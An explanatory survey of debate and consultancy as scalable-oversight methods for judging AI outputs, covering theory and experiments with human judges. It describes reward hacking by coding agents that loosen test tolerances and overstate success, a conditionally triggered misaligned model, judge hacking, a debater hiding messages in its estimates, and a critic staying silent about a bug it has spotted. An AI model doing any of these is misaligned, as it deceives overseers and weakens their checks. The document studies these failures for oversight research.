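# Debate between copies of a model as a way to judge whether an output is acceptable

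## Why a judge needs help to say whether an output is acceptable

Debate is a proposed way of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, and the judge decides which copy has won. The copies share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and only their prompts give them different roles. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

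A developer might want such a judge to decide whether a model has done something it should never do. It is easier to see why this would take an elaborate procedure if we start with how models acquire the wrong goals.

### Good marks for the wrong goal

Developers give a model a goal indirectly, by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and more than one goal can fit the same rewards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in levels where the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to that spot had earned the same rewards as getting the coin. An unintended goal is one that a model learns in training and that differs from the goal its developers meant to give it.

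A model can learn the wrong aim even when some training cases distinguish it from the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese lies elsewhere in a fraction p of the training mazes, and the highest possible score in any maze is 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then scores at most p less, on average, than a perfect mouse. Training only gets within some margin of the best possible score, so if p is smaller than that margin, training can end with a corner-seeking mouse. In the experiments, ordinary training kept producing corner-seekers until roughly one maze in ten had its cheese away from the corner.

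Language models behave in a similar way, though it is less clear whether "goal" is the right word for what lies behind their behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful or hostile answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have judged this model acceptable.

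A model that behaved well throughout training may still produce a bad output in use. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, works out a simple case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a model has behaved well on all n steps of training and will take m more steps in use, on the same kind of inputs. For someone who began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance of at least one bad output in use is m/(m + n + 1). If the model takes as many steps in use as it did in training, that chance is about one half. Most models face different inputs in use than in training, so the real chance is probably higher.

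### Adversarial training and what counts as acceptable

The natural remedy is adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves. An overseer labels the model's behaviour on those inputs, training penalises the behaviour labelled bad, and the search starts again on the altered model. For the mouse, the adversary favours mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, and these are soon mazes with the cheese outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this stopped the mouse from seeking the corner even when only one in a hundred of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere, a proportion at which ordinary training failed.

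Some inputs are beyond any adversary's power to construct. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, one of the three who proposed debate: a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. To build that input, the adversary would have to factor the number itself. Yet somebody may publish the factors one day, and the model would then meet them in use. Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task. It need only describe a situation ("an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048"), and Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. In Hubinger's version the overseer then makes two estimates, and the model's penalty is their product:

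penalty = P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

This is hard for the overseer, who must now judge behaviour that nobody has observed. Hubinger thinks the overseer would need tools for looking inside the model, which debate alone does not provide.

Acceptability is a standard that a model must meet on every input, even if its average performance is good. Hubinger takes from Christiano two conditions that any such standard should satisfy. First, developers should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a hard task much harder. "Every answer must be correct" meets the first condition but fails the second, because no model could meet it. "Never deceive the user" looks more promising. Under this standard, an honest mistake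 is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

The training depends on the overseer's labels. If the adversary finds an input that makes the model misbehave, but the overseer marks the output as fine, the training step rewards the behaviour it was supposed to remove. Wrongly rejecting an output does less harm. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it only withholds a reward the model had earned, whereas wrongly accepting an output teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reliable reward signal in the rare cases that expose the wrong goal. That is a fair assumption in a maze, where a few lines of code can check whether the mouse reached the cheese.

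### A case the overseer cannot settle

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test fails if a number the program computes differs from a reference value by more than 0.001, and the difference is 0.004. The agent raises the tolerance to 0.01, the test passes, and the agent reports that the problem is fixed.

Whether the looser tolerance is acceptable depends on why the test was failing. The old tolerance may have been a mistake that made correct code fail. Such mistakes are fairly common, and *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing numerical code for graphics processors, lists badly chosen numerical bounds as a known cause of flaky tests, which pass or fail for no good reason. But the looser tolerance may instead hide a rounding bug. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents write physics simulations, has cases of that kind. It reports real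 bugs in two of the failing submissions that came nearest to passing, which missed the tolerance by factors of 2.2 and 7.6. Changing the rounding of nearly every arithmetic expression in correct code never raised the error above 18% of what the tolerance allowed.

A miss by a factor of four might therefore look like a bug. But those benchmark tolerances had been carefully tested, and somebody may have typed the 0.001 in the user's file years ago without much thought. The edit itself doesn't help the judge decide, because an agent that aims at working code and has spotted a bad tolerance would submit the same one-line change as an agent whose unintended goal is to make tests pass. This makes the edit a contested case, meaning an output that the judge is still unsure about after a first review.

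An agent that sincerely misread the tolerance has made an honest mistake, but the judge has to label the output without being able to tell whether the agent was sincere. The standard here is therefore that an agent must not report a problem as fixed when its change only hides the problem.

A good programmer with a free afternoon could judge whether a model's code is acceptable, but programmers don't have time to check everything, and eventually they lose their advantage over the model. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate from tasks that a person cannot perform but can still judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Other outputs are too hard for a person to understand without help, or have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Julian Michael, a computer scientist then at New York University, asks in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge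 on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

This problem has already begun to appear in coding. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study in which the research group Transluce read transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Rogero expects checking code to become more of a bottleneck than writing it as agents outgrow the systems that verify them. More human feedback may not help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them more accurate.

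*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains the problem with simply training a model to report whether a piece of code is correct. Even if every training label is true, the model may learn to predict either the truth or what a human engineer would write on the label. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers on code that would fool the engineer, which is exactly where the developer wanted help.

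Still, the model is the obvious place to look for help, because if it is the strongest system around, nothing else is likely to understand its output as well. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models are better critics, though what they write is also harder to criticise. Hubinger's scheme also has the model oversee itself. The overseer is the model plus some procedure for getting more out of it, and he names debate as one candidate for the procedure. However, a copy may share the fault it is supposed to report, and may have a reason not to report it. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first for a reply to that, and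 so on to the end of the game, when anybody can count the score.

### Debate and consultancy

In the simplest form of the game that Irving and colleagues define, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

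When debate is used to decide whether to accept one particular output, the two debaters have different roles. The proposer produces the output, and the critic argues against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution, the critic reads it and writes a critique, and in a longer version the proposer gets a rebuttal. Each copy also reasons before it speaks, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. The judge model gives its verdict eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The game is called constant-sum because the rewards always add up to the same total. Elasky and colleagues use a looser arrangement in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win.

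In a debate over the tolerance, the proposer might argue that the old tolerance was a mistake because the program stores its figures in low precision, so correct code can miss by more than 0.001. The critic might reply that the change hides a rounding bug in line 41, which rounds each month's interest to three decimals before adding up the year. The proposer answers that any long sum drifts a little and that 0.004 is nothing to worry about. The critic then proposes moving the rounding to the end and restoring the tolerance to 0.001, and predicts that the test will pass. The judge would probably not have found line 41, but can move one line, run the test, and decide against the critic if it still fails.

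In consultancy, a consultant makes its case to a judge and answers the judge's questions, and the judge then decides without hearing from a critic. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that roughly the same thing happens whenever a person questions a chatbot and then decides whether to take its answer. If a developer trains the consultant on the outcome, it is rewarded when the judge agrees with it.

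Suppose the consultant in the tolerance case argues that the fix is acceptable because the program works in low precision and the old bound was too tight. The judge asks whether an error of 0.004 could matter to anyone. The consultant answers that it couldn't at this precision, because the report shows whole cents. The judge then asks whether the agent changed anything else, and the consultant truthfully replies that it changed only the tolerance. Line 41 never comes up, because neither the judge nor the consultant has a reason to raise it.

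The comparison between debate and consultancy depends a good deal on who picks the consultant's side. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the answer, which is wrong half the time, so the copy is equally likely to have to defend the new tolerance or attack it. Elasky and colleagues object that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the model has to argue for answers it would not endorse. They prefer open consultancy, where the model chooses its answer. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case for each side, and neither copy can rebut the other. For the tolerance, one copy would point to line 41 and the other would argue that long sums drift.

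### One verdict, or a training game

A developer can run a single debate to get a verdict on one output. The two copies argue about whether the output is acceptable, the judge decides, and the developer uses the verdict as a label, for instance in the penalty step of adversarial training. The debate doesn't change the debaters' weights. Elasky and colleagues study this use of debate. They prompt models to argue, collect the judge's verdicts, and count how often those verdicts match answers that a program can check.

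The other use of debate is to train the model. Kenton and colleagues have one model play both roles (self-play) and turn the judge's votes into rewards that adjust the weights both roles share. The judge model stays fixed. A critic that wins by finding the rounding on line 41 becomes more likely to look for similar bugs, and a proposer that keeps meeting this critic does better to fix the rounding and leave the tolerance alone. But a critic that invents a plausible bug gets the same reward as one that finds a real bug, provided the judge believes it. Training can then drift into judge hacking, where the model learns to win through the judge's errors instead of by being right. Training also lets the model practise persuading that particular judge, whereas a judge who gives a single verdict faces only the persuasive skill the model already has.

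Irving and colleagues note that if training goes well, the model can state its answer without a debate when it is used, because it should already have learned which answers hold up in one.

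## Theory: when honest argument is the winning strategy

Whether debate teaches a model to answer truthfully depends on which arguments win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter that may vary by setting. Where it holds, a debater that opens with a falsehood gives its opponent an easy win, so two debaters playing as well as they can will both look for the most convincing true thing to say.

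### From a long dispute to one checkable point

Irving and colleagues start with an example debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

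A debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali might never mention Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. A full comparison would branch into every such consideration and every reply to it, but a debate follows only one branch. If both debaters are strong, each picks the reply that hurts the other most, so the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. For this to work, a debater must lose if it switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, and refuting one of the opponent's points must be enough to win, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues warn that human judges might find the second rule unnatural, and might still believe an emotionally moving argument after another argument made alongside it turns out to be misleading.

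Suppose again that the test tolerance is looser, but the full test takes a day to run, so the judge can't simply try the critic's repair. The program adds up a year's interest on 10,000 at 5%, month by month. The reference value is 500 and the program's answer is 500.004. As before, the proposer blames the gap on low precision and the critic blames it on the rounding on line 41. The critic can ask about January alone, so the judge doesn't have to understand how errors build up in long calculations. One month's interest is 500 divided by 12, or 41.66667, and line 41 turns it into 41.667, which is 0.00033 too much. Twelve such errors make 0.004, the whole gap. The proposer can still claim that the program's number format could never have held 41.66667. The two sides now disagree about one number, which the judge can print just before line 41, and the critic wins if it is 41.66667.

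Debaters can locate an error in a huge calculation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose the proposer states how many prime numbers are below a billion. It must also state how many are below half a billion. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half, and after about 30 rounds they are disputing only whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

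### How far a weak judge could reach

To see what debate could achieve at best, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only questions it can solve within that time. If an adviser gives it a solution to check, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a giant sudoku has a solution. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can settle whether there is a move that no reply can beat.

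Each further turn extends the range of questions that debate can settle. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The proof is short, because any problem in PSPACE can be written as a game in which one side has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes, and the debaters play that game. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, since no trained model plays perfectly.

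The comparison understates what a single adviser can do. Consultancy allows the judge to ask questions, and a judge who can put unpredictable questions to one adviser can also reach PSPACE, by the classical theorem IP = PSPACE. The method behind that theorem needs access to the inner workings of the judge's procedure. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that anyone could supply such access for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-adviser methods for calculations that consult people, provided a few wrong human answers would not change the result. The theoretical case for a second debater is therefore strongest where the standard exists only in people's judgement and a few mistakes would change the answer.

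Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. Two debating programs had access to the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, then they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels of the digit, the classifier identified 59.4% of the images. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer for 88.9%. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

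Part of that gain comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the classifier chose any wrong one. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which is a fairer comparison and still an improvement. The debaters were search programs that could test their moves on the judge, so they came close to the perfect play the theory assumes, and they could not lie about a pixel's value.

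### Flaws that neither debater can find

Halving works only if the critic knows which half is false. Suppose the proposer claims that 8,633, which is 89 times 97, is prime. It supports this with nine smaller claims: there is no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on, ending with none from 81 to 92, just below the square root. Eight of these claims are true, and the critic quickly refutes the ninth by finding 89. With a number of six hundred digits, the critic and the proposer may both have no practical way to find a factor. Yet both can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing any factor, so they know that one of the smaller claims is false but not which one.

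The critic still has to choose one step to challenge. If an argument has 100 steps and one hidden mistake, a critic that guesses will miss the mistake 99 times out of 100. The judge then checks the chosen step, finds it true, and rules for the proposer. Telling judges to distrust long arguments doesn't solve this, because a correct argument of 100 steps looks the same.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose naturally in earlier experiments, so it may occur without anyone planning it. The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem because the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the critic would factor the number.

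### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the proposer write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic may dispute any step, so the proposer can't hide a flaw. An honest debater then needs little more effort than it would take to solve the task itself. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is, so people giving feedback on a whole contract would read only a set number of sentences.

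*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of the protocol that allows for the fact that people don't always answer the same question in the same way. At each step that depends on a person's judgement, the proposer estimates the probability that the person will say yes. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control alone, and this number and the estimate decide which answer the argument continues with. If the critic thinks an estimate is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge collects repeated answers to that question.

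The proof assumes that a small change in how people answer changes the outcome by at most K times as much. The number of judgements is fixed but can be very large. Even for K = 1, the constants in the proof require more than 19 million samples of the disputed answer.

The proposer also has to do extra work, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare to documenting every piece of a program so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. In the tolerance case, the proposer would have to justify every line that affects the interest figure before the critic had said anything.

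### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the short form but changes the critic's job. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. After a few rounds, a person judges the last claim. The prover's reward is larger the further the estimate was off in the direction the prover named. The prover is also rewarded during the debate for catching estimates that don't fit the previous round.

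Suppose that one of 100 smaller claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover then earns almost nothing, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

An honest prover can suffer from the same tactic. If all 100 claims are true, a dishonest estimator can still announce that one of them is false, and its estimates will again be off by only a point each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments that don't hang on any single claim. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, an argument is ρ-stable when

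P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100. If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has ρ = 4. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong.

If the prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right. A developer labelling outputs would then reject some good work, which does less harm than accepting bad work. The prover must also be able to answer each of its own smaller claims correctly.

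The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on how much more includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims in a round. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so a case with 100 claims would need many rounds. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this.

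Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false report could be enough to mislead the judge. The critic may then object that the case is too sensitive, and the proposer loses.

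When a paper's support is itself in dispute, the proposer breaks it down in the same way. With three levels and ρ = 4 at each, one debate has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, chance of catching a false claim. Three hundred debates would all miss it less than 1% of the time, while checking every branch would mean examining 970,299 end points. The guarantee here holds for each question separately, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and only if the estimator can adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed.

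The critic in this protocol only has to follow the structure of the argument and doesn't need to be able to tell which reports are false. For a majority vote, a short program could make the random choice. The protection comes mostly from requiring some slack in the proposer's argument, and a developer could get much of that protection by spot-checking a single adviser.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions, the number of questions needed to find a flaw grows in proportion to ρ raised to the number of levels. This limit is a problem for code, where one wrong line can make a program fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the prover for enough overlapping tests that no single test decides the result. Where claims depend on exact reasoning, they suggest using a proof that a computer can check and keeping debate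 for claims that need human judgement.

### How much the judge has to read

The judge's time matters too. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the debate the judge must read. Its main tool is cross-examination, in which the proposer writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation and the critic points to one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the critic's choice, then that operation's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with m operations, this takes at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. More generally, the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length are essentially those in PSPACE. For an input of a million bits, the paper puts the number at around 20.

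This result is compatible with the limit that Li and colleagues found because the two assume different critics. If the proposer can write out the whole calculation, an ordinary critic can check it line by line. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, nobody could write out or check the whole calculation, and the theorem relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. The count also measures work in bits read, but a person deciding whether a sentence in a contract is fair has to do much more than read it.

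### A winning strategy, or the only one

Most of these theorems show that the debater with the truth on its side can win by being honest. But a dishonest proposer also wins against a critic that is too weak to catch it, and many critics will be weak early in training.

The theorems also don't describe how the losing side behaves. If the looser tolerance is fine, the critic loses to an honest proposer whatever it argues, so it gains nothing by being honest. With a perfect judge, inventing a bug would do no better than conceding, but a fallible judge might believe the critic. In the 2018 game, both debaters can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, but a critic that must always attack has to defend one whenever the proposer is right.

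Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove something close to the stronger claim for prover-estimator debate. If training gets near the equilibrium they describe, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but only under strict conditions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 in their formula, to guarantee 95% correct answers, the prover can lack correct answers to its own smaller claims on at most one question in 25,600. The same limit applies to questions on which its argument is unstable.

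Even a debater that gives the right answer has some freedom in what it says. Holland and colleagues study a proposer that is trying both to win and to convey something else to the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge rejects an estimate only if it is off by more than a set margin, so the proposer can shift its estimates slightly up or down to encode a message. The amount it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues have the critic look for a consistent bias across several rounds, which narrows this freedom but gives the judge more work. Similarly, in an ordinary dispute, a critic that is right about line 41 might choose, from several true examples, the one that makes a rival's software library look unreliable.

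### Judges who make mistakes

A judge's chance of error can grow from the bottom of an argument to the top. With three levels and ρ = 4 at each, a 1% chance of error on each question at the bottom can become a chance of up to 64% at the top if the errors fall in the worst places. A majority vote will often cancel out random errors but may not cancel out errors that people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats these shared errors as a weakness of debate that a better protocol could only partly fix.

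*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such errors can be. Each of 369 people read one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so arguments not selected this way might have a smaller effect. Speaking order also mattered, without any trick. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

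Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several judges might do better than one. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting makes a shared bias worse. If each judge is right only 41% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time.

All the guarantees also depend on each debater trying to win, so they don't cover a critic that detects the problem in line 41 but doesn't report it, as a copy that shares the proposer's unintended goal might. Each debater must also play close to its best, which training may not achieve. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to catch lies, after which a debater that starts lying again wins for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based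 on debate* therefore requires guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviour, as well as good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Finally, the judge's errors have to stay within bounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Amanda Askell with the idea that debate helps only judges who have some minimum level of ability. The theorems don't establish whether people reach that level, so somebody has to have people judge debates and count how often they are right.

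## Experiments with human judges

Many experiments with human judges use questions about stories, which people can usually answer correctly if they have read the story but not otherwise. Researchers can therefore have people or models who know the story argue in front of a judge who doesn't, then check the judge's verdicts against an answer key.

### Short debates over an open text

The early results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and wrote short arguments, half for the right answer to a question and half for a tempting wrong one. They backed each argument with up to three extracts and earned a bonus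 whenever a judge chose the answer they defended. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. They saw either the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments.

The judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not help further, and a quarter of the workers said in a follow-up survey that they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was part of the reason, because the writers worked independently and did not rebut each other. The experiment was therefore closer to double consultancy than to debate.

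Six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a rebuttal to each argument. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped some travellers. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged, and the rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

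Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, now had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of the questions correctly without any arguments, 72.8% with the arguments, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. When the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer, the judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no clear difference.

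These judges could look things up for themselves, and they were right about three times in four without help. Time they spent on an argument left them less time for the story. The writers also could not answer the rebuttals. Neither experiment tested a judge who had to rely on the debate alone.

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judge. They used the harder QuALITY questions, which most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debating team, took turns in the different roles. Debaters and consultants could read the whole story and quote from it, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions in each round, and also gave a probability for each of the two answers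 and decided whether to continue. A consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write as much per round as two debaters together.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Michael and colleagues scored the judges on their stated probabilities, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who said "50–50" at the start and left would have scored −1. Judges of debates averaged −0.89 and judges of consultancies −1.24. The judges of consultancies would have scored better on average by ignoring the consultant, because they were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer and took several rounds to reach it.

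The bounty hunters show how an opponent can help a judge. No quotation can prove that a story never mentions bounty hunters, but in a debate the other side would quote a passage that did. If it quotes none, that is evidence for the claim. A consultant who makes the same claim has no opponent and could be hiding such a passage. Michael and colleagues suggest that human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did because judges had little reason to believe a consultant's claim without a quotation.

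The mistakes fit this explanation. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence. As the experts become more skilled, debate might become more accurate because honest debaters would overlook less evidence, and consultancy might become less accurate because dishonest consultants would hide more. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters in their experiment may have missed strategies that would have fooled the judges.

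When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage. The human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right less often when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%), because its lies were clumsy enough to recognize, while judges always had some reason to doubt an honest consultant.

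GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of its quoted text in debates repeated an earlier quotation, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated it well below the human debaters at answering the other side. Because GPT-4 lied badly, consultancy looked safer than it was with human experts. Its poor debating also removed much of the benefit of having an opponent. The sample was small enough that chance could have hidden a real advantage of around ten points for debate.

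The comparison between human debate and human consultancy was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months into the project and the group of participants changed over time.

### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether better AI debaters would change the result. They kept the hidden stories and verified quotations but used language models as the debaters. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. This selection did not use the right answers, which a developer would not have when relying on a debate to settle a case.

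In the main test, 21 trained judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges. Without the story, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. It gained little from a persuasive consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When it could read the story, it was right about 92% of the time.

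The researchers then ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. The more often a debater won against others, the more accurate the judge was when two copies of that debater faced each other. Selection made the debaters better at defending either answer, but it helped them more when they had the right one. In consultancy, selection helped most with defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, which left them more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods. Debaters have the same room to improve at this, but their opponents can quote the passages they leave out.

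Michael and colleagues expected this pattern, though most of the evidence for it comes from model judges. The trend was weaker when one model picked the arguments and a different one judged them. Khan and colleagues made only a rough comparison with human judges, who were less accurate with two less persuasive debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

The quotations also mattered a lot. The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could quote but not argue, less accurate when they could do both, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote, since a debater on the wrong side could then make up a story. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also benefited from the extracts but not from the arguments. Perhaps debaters help most by finding the passage that settles the question, and the prose around it gives a dishonest debater more ways to mislead the judge. The human judges' errors are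 consistent with this, since in 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

Judges were right more often when they were more confident. In debates where judges could not ask questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

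### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used a subject people have strong feelings about, COVID-19, rather than a story they had never read. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus compared with surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had sources to cite.

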